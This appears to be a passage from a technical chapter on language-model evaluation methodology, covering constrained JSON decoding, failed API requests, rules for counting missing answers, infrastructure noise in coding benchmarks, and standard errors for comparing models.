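Verma separated the two possible causes by testing three models on 200 GSM8K questions, with five seeds and reasoning switched off. The models answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested JSON, and then with the same prompt plus an enforced JSON grammar.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
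| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON raised two of the three scores, but enforcing it lowered all three, by 1.2 to 25.3 points. Verma therefore attributes the loss to the decoder, but doesn't say in the chapter whether the schema let the models write out their reasoning. If it didn't, that could explain much of Llama's drop.

Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They ran six open-weight models, again with reasoning off, on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when the engine enforced it. Of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect appeared with the request alone.

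Requesting JSON raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 4.2 points in Verma's test but lowered its MATH-500 score by 9.1 points in the other study, where enforcing the format increased the loss to 15.6 points. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured responses were shorter than the free-text ones, and that right answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. Part of the difference between the two results is probably due to MATH-500 being the harder benchmark, since shorter reasoning is more likely to lower accuracy there than on GSM8K.

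Grading errors may also contribute to the measured differences in accuracy. Lee and colleagues first graded MATH-500 with a rule-based scorer, which missed many correct answers in structured responses. When they used a language model as the grader, the average accuracy loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points. Verma's test may have had the opposite error, with the extractor missing some free-text answers that were easy to find in JSON.

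Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints on the answer itself, such as exactly four letters for Last Letter or a whole number from 0 to 999 for AIME. These constraints use the evaluator's knowledge to rule out wrong answers, so they give a model an advantage over one tested without them.

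Therefore, no fixed correction can convert a JSON score into a free-text score. An evaluator who needs JSON can run Verma's three conditions on a sample of questions to measure how much accuracy a particular model loses by using it.

Enforcement also slows generation, because the engine has to work out the allowed tokens at every step. In vLLM, Verma found that it slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, less than the expected factor of at least 2. At a batch size of 8, Qwen3-8B fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063.

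### When the model reasons first

When reasoning is switched on and the constraint applies from the first token, the model can't write its usual reasoning and has to fit any working-out into the schema's fields. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that this is especially a problem for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may need to write down partial results. A constraint that begins after the reasoning ends doesn't affect the reasoning.

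Lee and colleagues tested the second arrangement. The table shows the average change from free text in percentage points, over all four formats.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, off | GPQA Diamond, on | MATH-500, off | MATH-500, on | ZebraLogic, off | ZebraLogic, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6 | −1 | −7 | 0 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | +2 | −8 | +1 | −11 | +1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −2 | +2 | −5 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
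| Olmo 3 7B | −5 | +2 | −7 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +3 | −10 | −3 | −6 | −1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | +4 | −6 | 0 | +1 | +8 |

With reasoning on, most of the accuracy loss from structured output disappeared. This is the best evidence that structured output lowers a reasoning model's accuracy only slightly on such questions, but token limits weaken it. Turning reasoning on lowered Olmo 3 7B's free-text score on ZebraLogic from 69.3% to 51.7%, probably because many responses reached the limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. Truncation of both free-text and structured responses could hide a small format effect.

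Truncation can create a false difference between free-text and structured-output accuracy. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because thinking mode was still on and the token limit cut off its reasoning.

Some newer closed models lose little accuracy with structured output, even without reasoning. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano had slightly higher average scores when asked for a specific format than in free text. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that schema enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and two Gemini Flash models.

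Some combinations of model and format still cause large losses. GPT-5.4 nano did well with enforced JSON, but enforced XML lowered its MATH-500 score by 59.4 points. With XML, it often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a plan to solve the problem. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcing the output format cut Hermes-4-405B's accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0% but raised a weaker model's accuracy from 0% to 75%.

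### Valid JSON with the wrong contents

A grammar can require a number in a field, but it can't ensure that the number is right. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

Verma measured the same gap for tool calls with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether the function and arguments match the expected ones. The test used 40 questions per category for each of five seeds.

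| Model | Valid format, free | Valid format, enforced | Correct call, free | Correct call, enforced | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Enforcement made no difference to the two models that already wrote valid calls. Qwen3-8B's small gain probably came from calls that were correct except for their format. The last column covers questions for which no tool was suitable. Mistral-7B still called a tool on more than half of them, a weakness that doesn't show up in the format score or the correct-call score.

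Forcing a tool call can prevent an agent from finishing. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) enforced a tool-call schema on nine small local models. Every model produced a valid call in all eight single-step trials, but when a longer task required a call on every turn, the weaker models had no way to stop. One reached 869 turns before Tang and Zheng ended the run.

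### Failures that differ between providers and engines

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the JSON Schema standard, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), so a schema that works with one provider may cause an error with another. The benchmark repeated 210 data extractions in the providers' schema modes. None of the output was valid for financial filings, whose schema has 369 fields. Accuracy sometimes fell even when the provider accepted the schema.

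Self-hosted engines can also interpret the same schema differently. JSON Schema doesn't specify where spaces and line breaks may appear, and *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes that libraries may therefore produce different outputs.

Constrained decoding can still produce incomplete JSON if the response reaches the completion limit. The engine may stop before the closing brace, and a strict parser then rejects the whole response, even if the answer field is complete. A local server described in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) closes a tool call that the limit has cut off. The call then parses, but its last argument may be incomplete, so the evaluator still needs to check the stop reason.

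Tool calls also depend on the serving software. Tang and Zheng sent the same kind of tool request to four engines running the small model Phi-3.

| Engine | Result with default settings |
|---|---|
| Ollama | rejects the request because its template marks the model as lacking tool support |
| llama.cpp | accepts the request and returns text |
| vLLM | rejects the request until the operator turns on tool calls and chooses a parser |
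| SGLang | accepts the request but returns text instead of a structured call |

The harness replaced Ollama's error with a generic message in the model's turn, so a simple analysis would give Phi-3 a valid-call rate of 0%, although the model never ran. Choosing a parser doesn't always solve the problem. With vLLM's Hermes parser on, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B wrote its call in a code block that the parser didn't recognize. Verma had to exclude a reasoning model from the tool-call comparison for a similar reason.

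Benchmark designers have tried to make parsing fairer. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tries to parse each call in several formats in turn, but records the call as omitted if they all fail. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) has every model write calls between the same text tags, because some open-weight models lack native tool calls. But a common format can put other models at a disadvantage. Llama-3.2-3B made valid calls 82% of the time when Tang and Zheng combined its native format with written instructions, but only 44% of the time with a text format used for all models.

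### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

An evaluator can also let the model answer in free text and then use a second request to convert the answer to JSON. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy over a single structured response in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two.

The second request roughly doubled the number of tokens in these tests, which had reasoning off. For a reasoning model, the increase should be relatively small if the evaluator passes on only the final answer and turns reasoning off for the conversion. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one request. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the engine starts enforcing the format. This method added fewer than 15 tokens.

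The conversion itself can introduce errors. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a LaTeX grammar without examples, the two-step method scored 36.3 points below free text on ZebraLogic. When they gave it examples instead of the grammar, the method scored 4.5 points above free text.

A second step that converts answers can also make a score too high. Qwen3-8B scored about seven points higher on GPQA Diamond with this step than with its free-text answers, which copying alone can't explain. The conversion may have made unreadable answers readable, but the model may also have solved some questions again. The risk of solving questions again is greater if the second model is stronger. For example, Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to format answers from models as small as 1.7 billion parameters. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving the question out of the second request and telling the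 model to return an empty field if it finds no answer. They can then compare a sample of the converted answers with the original text.

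## Failed API requests and the counting of missing answers

Requests to hosted models sometimes fail, and the evaluator then has to decide whether to resend them and how to count questions that still have no answer. If 18 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions have no answer, two common counting rules can give scores seven percentage points apart.

### What the harness sees

| Failure | Usual cause | What the harness receives |
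|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | the harness sends requests faster than the provider allows | an error, usually with code 429 |
| Timeout | the response takes longer than the harness waits | no response; the harness's own software raises an error |
| Server error | a fault or overload at the provider | an error code in the 500s |
| Empty response | a fault in the engine, router or parser | a successful response without text |
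| Early cut-off | a fault, or a real limit below the requested one | a successful response that stops mid-sentence |
| Content-filter block | a safety system stops the question or the answer | an error, or a successful response with a refusal or no text |

Rate limits, timeouts and server errors normally interrupt the program, so the harness can log them and try again. Empty and cut-off responses are harder to notice because a request counts as successful when the server returns something in the expected form, even if the answer is missing or incomplete. A harness that checks only for errors then passes the text to the extractor, which finds nothing in an empty response and may pick an intermediate number from an incomplete one. In both cases, the harness records an ordinary wrong answer.

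The stop reason shows when a response has reached the evaluator's own limit, but a provider that cuts a response off early may report a normal end. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, therefore also checked the text. They flagged a response if it used up its token limit, or if it stopped on a function word (such as "the"), a dangling separator, or an unclosed quotation mark or bracket. They treated a missing final period as a weaker sign, presumably because many complete answers lack one.

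Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines an error rate for endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve a model. Rate limits and timeouts count against the endpoint, but invalid keys, used-up credits, safety blocks and responses that reach the tester's own token limit do not.

A multi-request session counts as failed if any request fails, so long agent tasks are especially vulnerable. If each request has a 0.5% chance of failing and the harness never retries, a session of 50 requests fails 22% of the time ($1 - 0.995^{50}$).

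### Epoch AI's comparison of providers

Epoch AI measured how much the provider affects scores by running the same open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and changing only the provider. It tested gpt-oss-120b at all three effort levels, GLM-4.6, a non-reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, and two versions of Kimi K2, one of them a reasoning model. Each score is an average of four runs, fewer than usual because of the cost. The harness retried a failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed.

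Scores differed between providers for every model. In *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, The Decoder described the chart of GLM-4.6's scores across 15 providers. Together and Fireworks scored around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%.

This gap is far too large to be noise. Four runs produce 792 responses, so the standard error from random sampling is about 1.4 points at a score near 80%. If lost responses were the only problem, a provider would have to lose half of them to lower a score from 80% to 40%.

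Epoch AI found several faults across the models it tested, and named the main providers affected by three of them.

| Fault | Providers named |
|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty or cut-off responses below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
| Real token limit lower than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
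| Timeout after 10 minutes | none named; a few responses |
| Endless repetition | none named; rare |

Rate-limit errors were most common for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, and they substantially lowered the affected providers' scores. AtlasCloud appears only in the row for empty or cut-off responses, so its low score probably came mainly from responses that looked successful. Fireworks was among the best providers of GLM-4.6 through its own API, but had two kinds of fault through OpenRouter. A provider's name alone therefore doesn't identify the service that an evaluator tested.

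Providers served GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that other new models also had bugs at first, which developers and providers fixed over time. High demand may have contributed, since GLM-4.6 also had the most rate-limit errors. Independent evaluators want to publish results soon after a release, which is when hosted versions of a model are most likely to score too low.

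Later results suggest that a model's age is only part of the explanation. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared providers' endpoints with a reference, its own deployment of the official weights. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error, but some for the older gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference. The most restrictive endpoints for GLM-5.2 cut off responses during the reasoning and scored half the reference score or less on 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark.

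Epoch AI marked lost responses wrong only in its provider test. Model scores on its benchmarking hub normally have to be free of errors, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a similar rule. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times, has staff review any question that still fails, and withholds results affected by persistent API failures.

### Retrying a failed request and retrying a bad answer

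If a rate limit or server error prevented the model from answering, a retry gives it the one attempt it should have had. If the model answered and the answer was bad, a retry gives it an extra attempt. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $e$ the chance that a request fails for technical reasons, and $k$ the largest number of attempts. If attempts are independent and the evaluator marks missing answers wrong, retrying only failed requests gives an accuracy of

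$$A_{\text{request}} = p\,(1 - e^k)$$

If no requests fail and the harness instead retries every wrong answer, accuracy is

$$A_{\text{answer}} = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The table uses $p = 60\%$, with $e = 20\%$ in the first row.

| What the harness retries | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 48.0% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Wrong answers | 60.0% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 97.4% |

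Retrying failed requests brings the score closer to the model's real accuracy of 60%, and further retries can't raise it above that, but retrying wrong answers pushes the score towards 100%. Evaluators sometimes report this higher score deliberately as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It is misleading only if they present it as single-attempt accuracy.

Retries work less well when failures come in clusters. If each attempt failed independently 20% of the time, only about one of Epoch AI's 792 responses would still be missing after three retries. For half to be missing, 84% of attempts would have to fail. Such a large loss is more likely to occur because several retries hit the same rate limit, or because faulty responses looked successful and the harness never retried them. Şenol and colleagues made at most five attempts per request and used exponential backoff,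 which lengthens the wait after each failure and gives a rate limit time to reset.

Retrying unreadable answers can raise a model's score, because each retry is another attempt at the question. Suppose each attempt is right 70% of the time, wrong 20% of the time and unreadable 10% of the time. Retrying the unreadable answers once raises the score from 70% to 77%, and retrying until every answer is readable raises it to 77.8% ($70/90$). Only unreadable answers are retried, so this rule favors models that often break the format.

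Excluding unreadable attempts from an average has the same effect. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes an older test setup that did this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model solves by writing a patch (a change to the code). The model had five tries per problem, and OpenAI averaged the success rate over the tries that produced a non-empty patch. If only two tries produced a patch and one of those worked, the model scored 50% on the problem, although only 20% of its tries had succeeded. A problem with no valid patch in any try counted as wrong. For o3-mini and later models, OpenAI switched to a setup in which such errors no longer affected results significantly.

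Retrying after a timeout can also inflate a score. A request may time out because the provider is slow or because the model is writing a long response. Suppose that on a set of hard questions, half the responses finish in time and 80% of those are right. The other half need longer, and only 40% of them would be right if allowed to finish.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retry, timeouts count as wrong | 40% |
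| Up to three retries | 75% |
| No time limit | 60% |

With retries, the harness keeps sampling until it gets a short response, and in this example short responses are right more often. Under greedy decoding, a retry would usually produce another long response and time out again. Raising the time limit avoids both problems if the aim is to measure capability.

### How different studies count missing answers

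Suppose a model answers 180 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, 144 of them correctly, and returns nothing for the other 18 even after retries.

| Rule for the 18 missing answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 144 / 198 | 72.7% |
| Exclude them | 144 / 180 | 80.0% |
| Count them as right | 162 / 198 | 81.8% |

As with truncated responses, counting the missing answers as all wrong and then as all right gives lower and upper bounds on the score the model would have had if no requests had failed. Here the bounds are 72.7% and 81.8%. Excluding the missing answers amounts to assuming that the model would have got 80% of them right, the same share as among the answers it returned.

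Published studies use all three rules. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models on chains of logical steps. They excluded responses that reached the context window or token limit and reported them separately. They argue that counting these responses as failures would confuse the model's ability with the hardware budget. But they counted finished responses without a readable answer as wrong.

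Lundy and colleagues counted timeouts and failed generations as correct, as they did unreadable answers, so that these failures wouldn't distort the search for hard questions. Timeouts had little effect in practice, since at most 0.35% of requests on any benchmark exceeded the two-minute limit.

| Study | Missing responses | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, provider test | API errors after three retries | wrong | reliability is part of the result |
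| Islam and colleagues | responses cut off by a context or token limit | excluded, reported separately | hardware limits are not reasoning errors |
| Şenol and colleagues | technical failures and empty responses | excluded, reported separately | a failed request reveals nothing about the model's behavior |
| Lundy and colleagues | timeouts, failed generations and unreadable answers | right | the search should not chase technical failures |

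Each rule suits its study, but scores calculated under different rules aren't comparable. In the example with 198 questions, the same model would score 7.3 points higher under the exclusion rule than under Epoch AI's provider-test rule.

A percentage also doesn't show how many answers remain after exclusion. Islam and colleagues report 100% accuracy for both gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the longest chains, which have 128 steps. The gpt-oss-20b result comes from 18 of 20 trials, so its bounds are 90% and 100%, while the Phi-4-reasoning-plus result comes from only three, so its bounds are 15% and 100%.

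Islam and colleagues ran Phi-4-reasoning-plus a second time on a larger GPU, with a context window of 32,768 tokens instead of 8,192, which provides a check on that result. With the larger window, the model solved 19 of 20 chains. Excluding the missing trials therefore gave a much better estimate than counting them as wrong, which would have given 15%.

On a different task, in which the model had to notice a contradiction, excluding invalid trials may have inflated its measured accuracy. The model got five of seven valid trials right (71.4%) with the small context window, compared with 47.5% of 40 trials with the larger one. The comparison is inexact because the contradiction came at the start of the prompt in all seven valid trials, whereas in half of the 40 it came at the end, where the model did worse.

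### Why excluding failures can bias a score

Excluding failed requests has little effect on measured accuracy if the failures are random. Rate-limit errors, for example, usually depend on how many requests arrive in a given minute, not on how hard the questions are. The remaining questions are then a smaller but still representative sample.

Timeouts are different because, like truncation, they mostly affect hard questions, which the model was less likely to get right. If $f$ is the share of missing answers, the accuracy without failures would be

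$$A = (1 - f)\,a_{\text{answered}} + f\,a_{\text{missing}}$$

where $a_{\text{answered}}$ is the accuracy on answered questions and $a_{\text{missing}}$ is the accuracy the model would have had on the others. Excluding the missing answers overstates the score by $f(a_{\text{answered}} - a_{\text{missing}})$, and counting them as wrong understates it by $f\,a_{\text{missing}}$. The table applies this to the 18 missing answers.

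| Accuracy on the 18 if answered | Score without failures | Error if excluded | Error if counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 0 | −7.3 points |
| 60% | 78.2% | +1.8 points | −5.5 points |
| 25% | 75.0% | +5.0 points | −2.3 points |
| 0% | 72.7% | +7.3 points | 0 |

Counting failures as wrong is the more accurate rule whenever the model's accuracy on the missing questions would have been less than half its accuracy on the answered ones, which here means below 40%. An evaluator can't directly observe the model's accuracy on the missing questions, but can estimate it by rerunning them with a longer timeout or through another provider.

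The bias can also change a ranking. Suppose a slow model and a fast model would both score 75% with unlimited time. If the slow model times out on 18 hard questions, as in the third row, excluding those questions raises its score to 80% and ranks it above the fast model, which still scores 75%.

Content filters cause a different bias because they tend to block questions on the same topics. A filter meant to stop dangerous biology or chemistry questions could remove harmless questions in those subjects from GPQA Diamond, so that physics makes up a larger share of the test. Under Artificial Analysis's rules, a closed model's score may fall if every available API blocks a question, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial.

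### Crashes in coding benchmarks

Agent benchmarks have further sources of failure because the model works in a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processor limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks through a command line. Anthropic had noticed that its scores differed from the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors made up to 6% of tasks fail.

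The cause was how Anthropic enforced the recommended resources. Its system guaranteed each container the recommended memory but killed any container as soon as it used more, so even a brief spike could end a task. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no limit.

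| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| 3x | 2.1% | within noise ($p = 0.40$) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points ($p < 0.01$) |

Extra memory, up to 3x, prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Excluding the crashed tasks would therefore have inflated the score. If a model solves 50% of all tasks and 5.8% crash, excluding the crashes raises its score to 53.1%.

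Above 3x, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The agents could also now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others code the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. Such a crash is the model's mistake if the benchmark is meant to test work under limited resources, and otherwise an infrastructure fault.

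Anthropic also varied memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. This effect is smaller, which makes sense because these tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the configurations are known to match. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of API delays, but has not measured this effect. Running an evaluation at several times and on several days would help average out this variation.

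The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new resource limits for version 4.0. They gave every task a timeout of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit timeouts and output limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The maintainers had not enabled a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens, so some of Sonnet 5's errors might have been avoidable.

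### Leaving out the same questions for every model

Some evaluators remove questions that don't work on their systems before testing any model. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI used a fixed set of 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, which it had validated on its own infrastructure. Epoch AI says OpenAI left out the other 23 because of infrastructure challenges.

Omitting the same problems for every model is less serious than excluding whatever each model fails to answer. All models in OpenAI's comparison face the same test, and a model can't improve its score by timing out on hard problems. But the omitted problems could be harder or easier than the rest. The best o3 version in the system card scored 71% without them, and its score on all 500 problems could have been anywhere from 67.7% to 72.3%.

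Developers have also left out different numbers of problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later releases. Epoch AI uses 484, excluding 16 problems that do not run reliably on its systems, for example because their tests need network access or the software versions are incompatible.

These 16 problems could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all the other problems and none of the 16. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect, because at least one run on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of them. When it recalculated GPT-5 mini's leaderboard score without the excluded problems, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. Publishing the list of excluded questions lets others make the same check.

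### When missing text makes a rank impossible to determine

Sometimes failures affect so many responses that no counting rule gives a usable score. This happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the study by Şenol and colleagues, which tested whether models indicate when they don't have an answer. The 3,000 questions cover topics such as invented people, recent events and values removed from a document. A model scores well if it declines or hedges instead of making up an answer, and if its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

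Fifteen models completed the test. About a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers stopped mid-sentence, although the provider had returned them as successful. The automatic classifier treated the fragments as real answers, which put the model in last place. If the flagged fragments were the beginnings of cautious answers, it would rank sixth. Şenol and colleagues concluded that its rank was undetermined. They left the model out of their main analysis but kept its scores in a descriptive summary.

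The API returned all of the roughly 1,000 truncated answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro as successful responses, so a harness that logged only errors would have missed them. Among the 42,000 records from the other 14 models, only two answers were missing because of provider failures that persisted through every retry.

Şenol and colleagues attribute the truncation to the provider, but hidden reasoning could also have caused it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, and its reasoning may have used up part of the 512-token answer limit. They rejected every response with reported reasoning tokens, but could not check services that don't report them.

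Şenol and colleagues fixed their truncation check before they looked at any scores and applied it to every model. This avoided the suspicion that they had left a model out because they disliked its result. They then recalculated the results twice, once without the flagged responses and once with flagged wrong answers relabeled as hedges. The results for most other models barely changed. GPT-5.4 mini ranked between 12th and 14th, and Amazon's Nova Micro between 11th and 13th, so both could stay in the analysis with a range of ranks.

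## How to compare closed and open models reliably

Even if every request succeeds and the extractor makes no mistakes, a benchmark score is only an estimate, because the benchmark contains a limited number of questions. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. The two lie within 1.96 standard errors of each other about 95% of the time. For a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond,

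$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} = 0.030$$

or 3.0 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore extends 5.9 points either way, from 71.1% to 82.9%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Example score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, two exams | 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | ±17.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 77% | 3.0 points | ±5.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90% | 1.3 points | ±2.6 points |
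| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% | 0.8 points | ±1.6 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The formula is also unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that solves all 30 AIME problems gets a standard error of zero, although a model that solves only 90% of such problems would have about a 4% chance of a perfect score.

### What repeated runs can reduce

A score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain, and on how the model happens to answer them in a particular run. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gets question $i$ right, and $k$ the number of runs. Then

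$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance of } q_i + \frac{\text{average of } q_i(1-q_i)}{k}\right)$$

With one run, this equals $p(1-p)/n$. Further runs shrink only the second term.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for one run at that score, so the choice of questions contributes a standard error of about 6.7 points ($8.3^2 \approx 4.8^2 + 6.7^2$).

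| Runs | Error from runs | Error from questions | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 4 | 2.4 points | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 6.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |

Ten runs are well worth doing if the evaluator wants to measure the model's accuracy on these 30 AIME problems, for example to check whether a new inference engine has changed it. They help much less with estimating its accuracy on competition mathematics in general, which requires more problems.

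### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels out of the difference. If models A and B each answer GPQA Diamond once, a paired comparison makes use of this by comparing their results on each question.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 134 | 18 |
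| A wrong | 6 | 40 |

A scores 76.8% and B scores 70.7%, a gap of 6.1 points. If the evaluator had only these two percentages, the standard error of the gap would be 4.4 points and the 95% interval would run from −2.6 to 14.7 points, so B could be the better model.

The 174 questions on which the models agree carry no information about which is better. With $b = 18$ questions that only A got right and $c = 6$ that only B got right, the paired standard error is

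$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{24 - 144/198}}{198} = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

The interval now runs from 1.3 to 10.8 points and excludes zero. An exact test leads to the same conclusion, because 24 tosses of a fair coin would split 18 to 6 or more unevenly only 2.3% of the time.

If each model has several runs, the evaluator can average each model's results on each question and take the difference between the two averages. The standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions, is the standard error of the accuracy difference. The models don't need the same number of runs.

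All of this requires per-question results, so Pape and colleagues want researchers to publish them alongside the average. Verma asks for the four counts in the table above as well as the net change.

The same formula can be used before an evaluation to calculate the smallest gap a benchmark can detect. If two models disagree on 12% of questions, as they do here, the smallest gap GPQA Diamond can detect is about five points. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 1,200 questions.

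### Published gains on small mathematics benchmarks

Hochlehnert and colleagues first surveyed how developers had tested 21 open-weight reasoning models on AIME 2024. Where developers reported their settings, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from 1 to 64. Between them, the developers had used at least seven evaluation programs.

They then tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time.

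| What changed | Largest reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed (20 runs) | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation program | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

AMC 2023 is another mathematics competition, with 40 problems in this version. The paper reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the higher figures are probably differences between the best and worst runs. In the paper's main results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 never exceed 8.9 points.

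Some of the other measured differences are also partly due to chance. The cluster comparison used averages of ten runs. For the model with the eight-point difference, five such averages would typically differ by three to six points from lowest to highest, even on identical hardware. The 4.5-point difference between evaluation programs is based on three runs with each program and appeared in only one of the two models tested. The other model scored 26.6% with both programs.

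Hochlehnert and colleagues included temperature zero, and several of their models are R1 distillations, which often loop under greedy decoding. This may explain why they found a large temperature effect, while Wu and colleagues found that temperature hardly changed Qwen3-4B's average accuracy.

They reran published models with at least ten runs on AIME and AMC, using the same evaluation program and type of GPU throughout and the best settings for each model. The table shows R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and seven versions that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning.

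| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

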